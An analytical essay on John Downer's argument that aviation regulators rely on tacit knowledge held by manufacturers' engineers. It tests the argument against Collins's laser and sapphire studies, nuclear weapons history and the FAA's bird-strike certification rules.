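# Tacit knowledge and the limits of expert regulators

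## The argument that regulators cannot judge complex designs directly

Governments control hazardous technologies such as aircraft and nuclear reactors through expert agencies, on the assumption that an agency's staff can tell a safe design from an unsafe one. Some sociologists of science and technology deny this for the most complex machines. They argue that sound judgement about such a machine draws on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through contact and practice and which nobody has written down or perhaps could. The engineers who build the machine have this knowledge, which the officials who approve it mostly lack. The sociologist John Downer made the argument most fully in a study of how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new airliners. The argument is general in form, so one can also ask whether it holds for reactors or advanced AI systems.

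### What the FAA certifies, and who does the work

Downer's *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009) starts from a remark made at an international air safety seminar in 1990 by Leroy Keith, a senior FAA official responsible for certifying transport aircraft. Keith said that the FAA "does not and cannot serve as a guarantor of aviation safety". He said that responsibility for safe design rests primarily and ultimately with the manufacturers, as responsibility for safe operation rests with the airlines. Downer takes the remark from a 1994 exposé of airline regulation by Ralph Nader and Wesley Smith, so it comes second-hand and from critics. Still, he reasonably asks why we should have a technology regulator if it hands responsibility for safety back to the companies.

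A technology regulator such as the FAA exists because passengers cannot inspect an aircraft and would not know what to look for. The agency writes standards, checks designs against them and tells the public the result. Its leaders have sometimes described that result in much stronger terms than Keith's. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades in 1996, the head of the FAA assured a Senate inquiry that when his agency calls an airline safe to fly, it is safe, and that "there is no gray area."

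Aviation regulators check new designs through type certification, in which they approve a new type of aircraft or engine before it enters service. Kenneth Mead (1993), in *Aircraft Certification*, described the process to Congress on behalf of the General Accounting Office, the federal audit body. Over about five years, the manufacturer gives the FAA plans, drawings, test reports and analyses, and builds a prototype for ground and flight tests. The certificate signifies that the basic design and systems meet minimum safety standards. However, an expert committee that reviewed the process after a 1979 crash wrote in the National Academies' *Improving Aircraft Safety* (1980) that a certificate showed compliance with the letter of the regulations "but not necessarily the spirit".

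Keith may have meant only that the FAA checks compliance while the builder is responsible for the product, and a building inspector could say the same. That reading resolves part of Downer's puzzle. The harder part is that the manufacturer's own engineers do much of the checking.

They do it as designees. A designee, as the FAA defines the term, is a private person or organisation that acts as a representative of the agency's Administrator. The practice is older than the agency. In the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), a rule that set up a comprehensive scheme for designating whole organisations, officials date the federal use of private persons to examine, test and inspect aircraft to 1927 at the latest. In type certification the important designees are the Designated Engineering Representatives. These are senior engineers, typically with 15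 to 20 years' experience, who hold key technical posts at the manufacturer and work on the aircraft they assess. The manufacturer usually nominates them and pays them; the FAA appoints and oversees them. (Some designees have no such tie: the FAA's *Individual Designees Overview* also lists independents, who may work for any client.)

Formally, the FAA keeps the important decisions for itself. In 1980 the National Academies committee reported that these included the regulatory basis for each project, the analytical criteria, every test proposal and all major flight testing. Downer argues that in practice the FAA kept fewer of these decisions as aircraft grew more complex, and by 1993 designees were handling up to 95 percent of certification activities.

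The FAA says it relies on designees because it lacks the resources to keep up with an expanding industry. Downer accepts that the agency is short of money and people, but he thinks this explanation leaves out the main reason.

### The argument step by step

Downer draws on science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make, test and accept scientific and technical knowledge. Researchers in this field watch scientists and engineers at work and repeatedly find that the work is less rule-bound than official descriptions suggest. Engineers argue over whether a test was good, interpret standards, and use their experience to fill gaps in the evidence. A figure in a certification file therefore depends on someone's judgement, and trusting the figure partly means trusting that person.

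Downer does not number the steps of his argument, but it runs as follows.

- **Premise 1:** Tests and rules do not settle whether a complex design is safe unless someone exercises judgement.
- **Premise 2:** Good judgement needs tacit knowledge, which people gain through closeness, meaning long hands-on involvement with the technology.
- **Premise 3:** Regulators lack that closeness and cannot get it.
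- **First conclusion:** Regulators must delegate technical questions to people who have it.
- **Premise 4:** Regulators can judge people where they cannot judge machines.
- **Second conclusion:** Regulators regulate by assessing whether the people who make and check the technology deserve trust.

Downer illustrates Premise 1 with a test in which engineers fire birds from a cannon into a running engine. The bird has to strike where the engine is most vulnerable, so somebody must first decide where that is. Somebody must also decide how fast the bird should travel. The FAA requires 200 knots and contends that a faster bird would stress the fan blade less, but the pilots' union doubts this reasoning. Both difficulties arise from a single requirement in one of the tests for one part of the aircraft.

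He supports Premise 2 with earlier STS work on tacit knowledge and with what engineers told him. One engineer wrote that no third party could assess his colleagues' understanding of subjects such as computerised flight controls or damage-tolerant composite structures. The engineer thought the best available way to distinguish people who can do the work from those who merely talk well was to ask their peers.

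Few people dispute the first half of Premise 3, that regulators lack closeness. A later committee observed in a 1998 National Academies report that manufacturers and operators have "much greater access to, knowledge of, and experience with their aircraft" than the FAA has. Most of the premise's problems are in the second half, the claim that regulators *cannot* get that closeness.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the regulator cannot make the judgement itself. The first conclusion, that it must delegate, requires two further assumptions. One is that somebody has to make the judgement, so the regulator cannot simply withhold approval until it understands the design. The other is that the people close enough to the design to judge it work mainly for the manufacturer. If people at airlines or university laboratories were close enough, the regulator could delegate to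 them instead. Both assumptions are plausible for airliners, but they need not hold for every technology.

Premise 4 gives the regulator something it can do. Judging whether a fan blade will hold takes a great deal of knowledge about fan blades, but regulators may be able to learn whether an engineer is careful, honest and respected just by moving among engineers and listening, as FAA staff do throughout a project. Downer concludes that the agency "quietly assesses the people who build aeroplanes in lieu of assessing actual aeroplanes", which he calls second-order regulation. This is also his answer to the puzzle about Keith. The public wants a witness who is both independent and expert. Because none is available, the FAA, which is independent but lacks the expertise, vouches for experts who are not independent.

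### Money, secrecy and corruption

Downer argues that regulators face what he calls an epistemic barrier, meaning that they cannot judge a design for themselves because they lack closeness to it. This differs from the familiar complaint that regulators are underfunded, denied information, or corrupt.

Downer contrasts the FAA with a health department that has too few inspectors. The department cannot visit every burger restaurant, but it can check a sample, because its inspectors can judge any restaurant they visit. In his view, the FAA faces an epistemic barrier that would undermine even a single judgement, whereas a shortage of funds only limits how many judgements a regulator can make. *Repentance as Rebuke*, an article on moral injury in safety engineering, instead blames deregulation and cutbacks for leaving government agencies dependent on manufacturers' know-how. If that is right,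 the problem resulted from political decisions that politicians could reverse.

Secrecy is a poor explanation for regulators' difficulty in judging complex designs, because the FAA receives the documents. Lockheed estimated that it would submit about 300,000 engineering drawings and changes and 2,000 engineering reports to certify one new wide-body airliner. The National Academies committee found that FAA staff in most cases gave the substance of such submissions only a cursory review, and more disclosure would have added to the material they had to read. The example is imperfect evidence, since people skim when they lack time as well as when they lack understanding. Still, it shows that an agency can have all the documents and be no closer to a judgement.

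Corruption and regulatory capture, the slower process by which an agency comes to serve its industry, both require someone's interests to distort the outcome. The barrier Downer describes would remain even if every official and engineer were scrupulous. The problems are connected, because an agency that depends on a company for its understanding is easier for that company to capture, but solving one does not necessarily solve the other.

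### A strong and a weak reading of Premise 3

The claim that regulators cannot get close enough to complex designs to judge them directly has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, no budget would make it possible. On the weak reading, it is possible but impractical, because it would cost too much, take too long, or require duplicating much of the industry.

Downer takes the strong reading when he writes that the FAA "would be ill-placed to make informed judgements even with infinite resources". Two pages later, however, he gives the weak reading, describing the designees' level of involvement as "not practical for FAA personnel", and he cites the 1980 committee for this.

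The committee itself made an even weaker claim, that it was impractical for FAA staff to match the designees' familiarity with the details of drawings, analyses and tests. It did not think that they needed to. It proposed a central engineering organisation, starting with 20 to 30 specialists, who would review each design at key stages, ask probing questions and examine a small sample of the data. The committee believed that such a team could satisfy itself that an aircraft would be airworthy without detailed knowledge of every drawing. This challenges Premise 2 as much as Premise 3, since it implies that a good judge of a design can know it in less detail than its builders do. The committee also recalled that FAA employees had once written one of the earliest books on flutter, a dangerous vibration of aircraft structures, and it urged the agency to regain expertise of that order, which suggests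 that it thought a regulator could have such expertise.

Downer quotes an official judgment that the designee system is "not only appropriate but indispensable" and attributes it to a 2004 government audit. The same sentence appears in the 1980 report, a few pages after the proposal for the central team, where it describes a system for *augmenting* the FAA's ability to review designs. The committee wanted both the designees and a more expert FAA.

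When the FAA certified the Boeing 747-400 in the late 1980s, its engineers did not understand the flight management system, the computer that runs the aircraft's navigation and monitors other systems, and they left its approval to Boeing's designees. Downer uses the case to illustrate the barrier to judging complex designs directly. Mead, who told Congress about the same case, blamed poor guidance, thin training, too few in-house experts and high staff turnover, all of which he thought the FAA could fix. This episode, too, fits both explanations, since the engineers would have failed to understand the system whether they lacked training or no training could have brought them close enough to the technology.

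Taken literally, the strong reading looks false, because a government with infinite resources could set up its own aircraft builder and let its staff learn by building. One of Downer's correspondents, a former aviation engineer, raises the idea of a certifying organisation parallel to the existing manufacturers, but laughs at it. The idea is laughable because it would be so expensive.

A better defence of the strong reading assumes that closeness to a particular design comes only from working on it. Officials who acquired it would then have joined the design team and gained a stake in the result, so they would no longer be the outsiders the public wanted. More funding would not solve this problem. Downer comes near to this argument when he writes that modern societies have trouble combining credibility with expertise. However, the argument concerns officials' independence and does not show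 that they could never know enough.

If the strong reading is right, regulators have no choice but to delegate, and Downer can fairly call criticisms of the designee system "largely moot". If only the weak reading is right, the "must" in the first conclusion weakens to "will, given what anyone is prepared to spend", and a legislature may reasonably ask what it would cost to delegate less. Downer's evidence about the FAA supports the weak reading well, but for the strong reading he has to rely on general sociological findings about tacit knowledge.

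### The later versions

Downer published a revised version in the *British Journal of Sociology* as *Trust and technology* (2010). The new title omits the earlier one's claim that regulators assess the social "in lieu of" the technical, and the abstract opens with the "dilemmas" of expertise instead of a "problem". In both abstracts, Downer claims in almost the same words that regulators of high technologies face an "inevitable epistemic barrier" that "forces" them to delegate.

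A larger shift came seven years later in *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017). Downer still holds that tests and models cannot show a system to be as reliable as the FAA demands, which for safety-critical systems means an average of over a billion flight-hours between failures. But airliners in service have been about as reliable as the FAA predicted, and he now asks how this is possible. His answer is that new airliners closely resemble old ones. The regulator looks at how earlier systems have performed, satisfies itself that the proposed changes will do no harm, and assumes the new design will do about as well. Concorde departed from the standard design, and its one fatal crash in roughly 50,000 flights made it, statistically, about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners.

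This account is consistent with Premise 1 but weakens the second conclusion. A regulator who consults a service record is relying on something other than the good character of engineers, and where designs change slowly, that record may supply much of the basis for the regulator's judgment. But somebody must still decide whether a change is small enough for the old record to apply, which requires knowing the design.

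## Tacit knowledge and the evidence for it

Downer bases Premise 2, the claim that judging a complex design requires tacit knowledge, partly on earlier work in STS. The best-known studies follow physicists who were trying to repeat other physicists' work. They did not look at regulators, so how well they support Premise 2 depends on what they found.

### Polanyi's idea and Collins's definition

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist who worked in Britain in the mid-twentieth century. Dennis quotes his summary, "we can know more than we can tell," in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. The usual example is riding a bicycle. Most adults can do it, but hardly any can say how they stay upright, and nobody teaches a child to ride from a list of instructions.

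Polanyi had a political reason to care about tacit knowledge. According to Dennis, he feared that governments would take over science, as he thought Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had done, and in 1940 he helped found a society that opposed state planning of research. If the knowledge that matters in research is personal, the state cannot possess it, and only people who have done research are fit to manage research. So from the start, tacit knowledge served as an argument against outside supervision of experts. The idea may still be true, but experts benefit when others believe it, so their claim that outsiders cannot understand them needs evidence beyond their word.

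The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot or have not set out in formulae, diagrams, descriptions or instructions. A regulator who orders engineers to disclose such knowledge might succeed if they have just not written it down, but gains nothing if they are unable to.

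### Why some tacit knowledge is unavoidable

In an earlier paper, *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) argued that all knowledge, even mathematics, has a tacit part. His example is learning to use the symbol *x* in algebra. A teacher can give a pupil rules for solving an equation: get all the *x*'s on one side, add them up, divide by the number in front. To follow these rules, the pupil must already know what counts as an *x*. It is the same symbol in chalk, print or ballpoint, on any day of the week, but a capital or italic *x* may mean something else. The symbol can also stand for different numbers in different equations, even though the pupil is using it "in the same way" in each.

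A teacher could write rules for all of this, but each rule would contain words that the pupil must know how to apply, and so would need a further rule. The list would grow until it resembled a list of every past use of *x*, and even that would not tell the pupil how to use *x* next time. Collins remarks that it makes sense to say "Mr Jones taught me to solve equations in the third week of January 1947", but not that Mr Jones taught me to use symbols that week. The argument derives from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

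The argument is good, but it doesn't establish all that Downer needs. The ability to use *x* is tacit, but nearly everyone who has been to school has it, including the staff of the FAA. Premise 2 requires tacit knowledge that the makers of a technology have and other competent people lack. Philosophy cannot show that such knowledge exists in a given field, so showing it requires empirical research.

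### Building a laser from published papers

Collins studied the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one early in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it early in 1970. The machine was fairly small and inexpensive. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built one could build the simpler version in a few days.

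In the summer of 1971 he located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He found them by asking each laboratory for the names of others. As a check, he sent a questionnaire to every British physics department, went through research grant applications and traced citations, and found no others. He interviewed members of all seven, and later of five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

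Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. Several had tried, some with preprints and internal reports as well as published articles. The laboratories that succeeded had each learned from a laboratory that already had one, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Four of the twelve links between laboratories involved somebody moving to another laboratory for a time. Even this contact was often not enough at first, and people made more visits and calls.

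One reason was that the successful builders did not fully understand their own machines. One scientist said he had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked. A member of the original Canadian laboratory looked at a laser that others had built and saw that its success depended on an electrical property of the transformer that everyone then thought insignificant. He said he could see this only because of his previous experience.

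Written information could also mislead. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One British group found this impossible. But another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. An inspector who checked these two lasers against the equations might have failed them both.

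Collins reports in a footnote that he twice heard of failed attempts to learn to build a laser from someone who "had all the particulars" but had not built one himself. Every laboratory that passed the skill on had a working laser of its own. A regulator who has a complete certification file but has never built an aircraft is in much the same position as those intermediaries, although two anecdotes are weak evidence for a general rule.

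Rivalry accounts for some of the failures. Scientists Collins interviewed admitted that they answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything, and one said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." Another said that a published article always gives enough to show that you have done the work but never enough for anyone else to do it. A regulator can demand information that a rival laboratory cannot, so this kind of withholding should be less of a problem for the FAA than it was for British physicists.

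By the time Collins wrote, somebody had published a far more detailed article, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university group had set out to follow it. The group first telephoned its authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from a different material. Collins published before the group had finished. He also acknowledges that he had chosen a favourable case. Few scientists had learned the craft during their training because the field was new, and the craft was easy to see because the work was experimental.

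### Repeating the Russian measurements of sapphire

Collins's later study is stronger in one respect, because he could watch the skill pass from one person to another. The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how long an object made of it rings when struck. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, since a purer ring would add less noise to the measurements. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Collins reports that groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999. Some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures.

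In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 different ways of suspending it, but the highest Q they measured was about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said, and they continued to believe him. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece, they spent 90 hours in the laboratory in a week, and in mid-June they measured a Q of over 100 million. Later a member of the Glasgow group repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

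The hard part was stopping the crystal from losing energy to whatever held it up. The Glasgow physicists had hung it from steel piano wire, and Checkhov used fine Chinese silk. He kept his suspensions as short as possible, whereas they had used long ones like those the full-scale detectors would need. They had pumped out the vacuum chamber for two and a half hours before each run. He halved that time, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for exploratory work and let him make more attempts. The thread also needed grease, in an amount that nobody could specify. Checkhov sometimes applied it by drawing the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group took up the method and found that only some people had suitable skin, and their laboratory notebook records a switch from "George-grease back to Fred-grease".

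They said they had learned patience above all. Earlier, they would have accepted a figure as the Q if several runs in a morning gave it. Checkhov would spend days changing one thing after another by tiny amounts before he believed such a result.

The Glasgow group needed three separate weeks of contact to acquire the knowledge it lacked. That is encouraging for anyone who thinks a regulator could get closer to a technology. But the learners were accomplished experimenters who had their own apparatus and had already failed with it many times, so they knew what to watch for. An official present for the same three weeks would have learned less. Contact was not strictly necessary either, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had repeated the Russian result independently, with tungsten wire.

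The Glasgow physicists also came to trust the Russian results within days of arriving in Moscow, before they had seen a single high reading, because they saw how carefully the Russians worked. They judged the people instead of the measurement, which is the ability that Premise 4 attributes to regulators.

### Five kinds of tacit knowledge and how each could reach an inspector

Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that pass between scientists in this way. He had in mind visitors who want to repeat an experiment, whereas an inspector wants only to judge one. Still, Collins's account suggests what it would take for an inspector to acquire each kind.

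| Kind | Why it stays unsaid | Example | What might move it to an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The holder keeps it back, or a journal has no room for it | A trick of the trade that a laser builder will not volunteer | Disclosure, if the regulator can compel it |
| Mismatched salience | The holder does not realise that the other person needs telling, who in turn does not know what to ask | The very short suspension for the sapphire | A visit during which they watch each other work |
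| Ostensive | Pointing, showing or feeling conveys what words and pictures cannot | How much grease on the thread is enough | A visit with hands on the apparatus |
| Unrecognised | The holder does something that matters without knowing that it matters | The transformer that laser builders thought insignificant | Working alongside the holder, or research that uncovers the cause |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do it without knowing how they do it | Speaking one's native language correctly | Apprenticeship; nobody knows how to write it down |

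Unrecognised knowledge is hard for inspectors to obtain. A visiting scientist picks it up by copying the host's habits, and neither of them notices that anything important has passed. An inspector who only watches and asks questions doesn't get the chance to form those habits. The host can't disclose the knowledge even when legally compelled to, because the host is unaware of having it.

Collins later regrouped the kinds under three headings in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). *Relational* tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of relations between people, who may keep secrets, misjudge what others need to hear, or not have noticed what they know. It includes the first four kinds in the table, and in principle people could make any particular piece of it explicit. *Somatic* tacit knowledge lies in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Someone might write out the physics of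 balancing, but a rider could not apply it fast enough, so an inspector who needed the skill would have to practise. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, like knowing how to ride in a particular city's traffic, which depends on what other road users expect. People acquire it by living among those who have it, and Collins thinks that nobody knows how to make it explicit.

How much an inspector can learn therefore depends on which kind of knowledge engineers mostly have about their designs. If it is mainly relational, legal powers, long visits and good questions should uncover much of it. If much of it is collective, the inspector can acquire that part only by joining the community.

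### Whether "tacit" only means "not yet written down"

A sceptic may say that this knowledge is called "tacit" only because scientists haven't taken the trouble to write it down. The sapphire study partly supports this view. By Collins's own classification, none of the knowledge that passed from Moscow to Glasgow was of the uncognised kind, because both groups already spoke the same scientific language. His article names the silk, the short suspension, the weaker vacuum and the grease, so someone measuring sapphire now could start well ahead of where Glasgow did. In this well-documented case, most of what looked like mysterious skill could be put into words once somebody had noticed it.

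Yet the Russians had already written some of it down. Their book on the subject, available in English since 1985, stated that a film of fat between thread and crystal was important, and it even mentioned pork fat. It also contained a drawing of a crystal on a very short suspension, but Collins points out that a reader could easily take this for a rough schematic not drawn to scale. The Glasgow group used a different grease and long suspensions until Checkhov came. Readers could not tell from the book which details to take literally or how much they mattered. Aviation regulators are in a worse position than the readers of this one short book because they have far more documents to read.

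Collins has his own reply to the sceptic, whom he calls a reductionist. He leaves open whether science will one day explain every human ability, because the answer makes no difference for now. Everything people can currently put into words rests on abilities, such as language itself, that nobody yet fully understands. And as long as science keeps moving, there will always be new experiments that even the people performing them do not yet fully understand. The second point is more useful here because it implies that new work will always involve some tacit knowledge, even though no particular piece of it has to stay tacit.

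Premise 2 therefore depends less on whether knowledge is tacit in principle than on whether it is still tacit when the regulator has to decide.

Collins also suggests an easy partial remedy. Scientists should report how hard a result was to get by stating how many months and failed attempts it took at first and how many runs it still takes. Journal articles usually leave this out because admitting difficulty looks like weakness. These figures would show how much skill the result required, though they would not teach the reader that skill. A regulator could ask a manufacturer for the same information about a test and understand the answer without being close to the technology.

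### How craft becomes routine

Knowledge that is tacit in one decade often becomes explicit in the next. Collins describes four ways this happens, some of which help a regulator more than others.

People learn what was not obvious to them by talking and visiting one another. This deals with concealed knowledge, mismatched salience and ostensive knowledge. As research advances, scientists also discover which of their habits mattered and can tell others about them without meeting. In both cases, an inspector could then find the knowledge.

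Sometimes a skill spreads through a whole community but remains tacit, so more people have it and still none can explain it. This doesn't help an inspector who reads documents, but it gives the agency more people to hire or consult, some of whom may not work for the manufacturer. The more widely a skill has spread, the less safely Downer can assume that a design's maker employs most of the people close enough to judge it.

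Finally, somebody may build the skill into a machine that others can switch on. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. Similarly, physicists in the 1930s who wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often could not build one without bringing in a student of its inventor, but a company today can buy a sophisticated accelerator for industrial use. This helps an inspector only in part, because although the user no longer needs the skill, someone still has to judge the machine, and the people who know what went into it are its makers.

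All four take time, so Premise 2 should be strongest for a new technology and weaken as the technology settles. Downer's cases fit this pattern. The flight management system that the FAA's engineers could not cope with was new at the time, whereas airliners as a whole change slowly.

### Nuclear weapons as a large-scale test

The Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made the most ambitious attempt to find tacit knowledge in a large engineering project. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argued that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned it from the old, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". People could make them again, but they would have to reinvent much of the work rather than simply copy it.

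Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence is partly historical. Their newspaper summary of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, describes how the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

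The book version of MacKenzie and Spinardi's study, a chapter in *Knowing Machines*, also draws on interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that even their best computer programs only approximated reality. They relied on judgement, which they had formed by working beside experienced colleagues and taking part in tests. Dennis reports that the American laboratories took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level.

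The remaining evidence comes from the spread of nuclear weapons. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the first American implosion bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and set out to copy it, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also tried to copy it, with the help of more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and took five years. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every later programme took longer than the first.

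These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. Britain had personal contact and the Soviet Union had only documents, so on a simple view of tacit knowledge Britain should have finished sooner. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute some of the British delay to obstruction within the government and a shortage of resources. This is plausible, but it means that a programme's length depends on many things besides missing skill, as they acknowledge. Nearly all the programmes also had to produce their own nuclear material, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the first tests abroad all seem to have succeeded, which counts against a strong version of their thesis. They also concede that the designers may have stressed judgement because they opposed a ban on testing, but note that designers who favoured a ban described their work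 in the same way.

An American experiment of the 1960s seems to refute this directly. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists to design an atomic bomb. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) recounts that the organisers of this "Nth Country Experiment" chose them for their ignorance of the subject and gave them no secret information. They began in a university library, worked part-time for three years, and submitted a design in 1967. A weapons designer later told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. According to the National Security Archive, the experimenters concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

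The experiment weakens the idea that outsiders can never master such a design, since three capable people did so in three years without an apprenticeship. But nobody built the weapon, and much of the difficulty at Los Alamos had been in building it. The three also had help. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and experienced designers who stayed anonymous calculated the result and sent it back. They found out that their design was good when an insider told them. They had learned enough to produce a design, but the authority to judge it stayed with people who had made weapons before, and a regulator needs to be able to make that judgment.

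For intelligence analysts, Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. This moderate conclusion fits the record better than the idea that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. Later scholars of disarmament make similarly modest claims. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of several changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse. On this evidence, a regulator who lacks closeness is in the same position as a latecomer to weapons design, slow and error-prone but not permanently shut out, which favours the weak reading of Premise 3.

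The weapons designers also described what happens to judgement when testing stops, which bears on Premise 2. The United States observed a voluntary test moratorium for three years from 1958. Older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that in those years their colleagues relied more on computer programs and trusted them more, especially as senior people left. One said that people started to "believe the codes are absolutely true". When testing resumed, an underground test showed that the designers had severely underestimated how ageing affected the weapons.

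In 1993, 22 leading current and retired members of Los Alamos met to discuss the future, expecting a permanent end to nuclear testing. One of them predicted "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons", especially if the designs were their own. But the design teams Gusterson (2005) describes, who no longer tested, were less complacent than he feared. They worried that even a change of epoxy might stop an old weapon from working.

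Years of close work on the weapons were not enough to keep these designers' judgement sound, and they still needed explosions to correct it. The physicists in Collins's studies could also check their work against results, on a smaller scale. A laser either fires or does not, and the Glasgow group could tell from a low Q that something was still wrong. In each case people knew what success looked like and could keep trying until they reached it. Engineers who certify an airliner have no such check on the failures that matter most, which should be too rare for any test programme to reveal. They have to rely on models and tests of parts, and then decide what the results mean.

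## Why tests and rules do not settle whether a design is safe

According to Premise 1, no test or rule settles whether a complex design is safe without someone's judgement. The bird-strike test for jet engines is a good example to examine because it seems to leave so little to judge. Engineers fire a bird into a running engine, and the engine either survives or does not. We can also compare the test with a famous accident, the 2009 ditching of an airliner in the Hudson River, after which the FAA concluded that its bird tests had left something out.

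### What engineers fire at an engine

The United States had no bird standard for turbine engines before 1965, according to a timeline in the FAA's *Turbine Engine Bird Ingestion Standards*. In 1960, an airliner leaving Boston struck a flock of starlings and crashed, killing 62 people.

*Epistemological Chicken* (Downer 2009) describes the bird-strike tests in force at the time of the Hudson accident. Engineers mount the engine on an outdoor stand, run it up to full power and fire birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. One test uses a single four-pound bird, or one of up to eight pounds for very large engines. Others use eight birds of a pound and a half in quick succession, or sixteen of three ounces. An engine can pass the large-bird test even if it is ruined, provided it does not catch fire, throw fragments through its casing or become impossible to shut down. In the tests with smaller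 birds, it must keep running and lose no more than a quarter of its output.

Each of these choices involves a guess about what matters. The FAA prefers freshly killed birds, because a thawed one may contain ice or have dried out. It specifies the weight but not the species, so chickens stand in for gulls and ducks. Yet an airline once blamed heavy engine damage on a cormorant's chunky build. Smithsonian Magazine's *Strike Out* reports that some engine specialists worry that farm-raised birds are flabbier than wild ones of the same weight and do less damage. Sixteen small birds in a neat line represent a flock, but one airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas.

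These doubts stem from what philosophers call the problem of relevance. A test is informative only if it resembles real use in the respects that matter. The sociologist Trevor Pinch argued in a 1993 article on testing that somebody has to judge this resemblance, since the test result cannot show it. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, adds that this judgement is never complete, because testers can control only a finite number of factors and any of the others might matter.

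That is true of every test, even of simple appliances, so it shows little on its own. A sceptic can fairly ask for a case in which testers left out something that mattered.

### 200 knots or 250

The bird has to do its damage where the engine is most vulnerable. Engineers identify the worst case using the Critical Impact Parameter, which FAA guidance defines as a quantity describing stress, strain, deflection, twist or some other condition. Downer reports that for most modern engines this is the stress on the leading edge of a fan blade. On other designs it may be the stress at the blade's root. A wide blade might instead break at the rear edge of its tip, or twist in its socket and hit the next blade. So engineers need a theory of how this particular engine would break before they can set up the test, although finding that out is much of the test's purpose.

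The right speed depends on the same theory. The FAA chose 200 knots for the large-bird test, roughly the speed of an airliner taking off or landing, when most strikes happen. Critics thought the test should use 250 knots, the speed limit below 10,000 feet. The pilots' union added that some aircraft were flying faster than that.

The FAA argued in *Airworthiness Standards; Bird Ingestion* (2000) that a faster bird is not always worse for an engine. A faster bird is worse for a part that stands still, such as a guide vane, because it brings more momentum. But a spinning blade cuts a slice from the bird, and the stress on the blade depends on the weight of the slice and the angle at which it lands. These depend on the speed of the bird, the speed of the blade and the blade's twist. The stress is greatest at a particular bird speed, which the FAA put between 150 and 220 knots for most conventional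 engines. The pilots' union had already called the slice argument an unproven assumption.

The FAA conceded that air traffic controllers had begun to allow speeds above 250 knots near some busy airports, at heights where birds are common, and it promised to study this further. The current regulation, *§ 33.76 Bird ingestion* in the eCFR, still sets the test speed for a single large bird at 200 knots.

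In the Hudson accident, on 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 was flying at about 230 knots when it struck a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet. Each engine took in at least two birds and lost all its thrust. Both had major damage to the core, the compressor stages behind the fan.

The FAA's *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2023) explains why the existing test with medium-sized birds did not adequately test the engine's core. Testers ran the engine at full take-off power, which is ideal for testing the fan blades, but a fast fan flings the bird outward, away from the core. During a climb the aircraft flies faster and the fan often turns more slowly (at about 82 percent on Flight 1549), so more of the bird reaches the core. For new engine designs, manufacturers must now also fire a medium bird at the core at 261 knots (an indicated airspeed of 250 knots at 3,000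 feet), with the fan at its lowest climbing speed. If none of the bird would reach the core then, they test at the slower speed of a landing approach instead.

| Part of the engine | Worst conditions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary parts at the front | A fast bird | More momentum at impact |
| Fan blades | A bird at about 150 to 220 knots in most conventional engines | Worst combination of slice weight and angle |
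| Core | A fast bird and a slow fan | The fan throws less of the bird outward |

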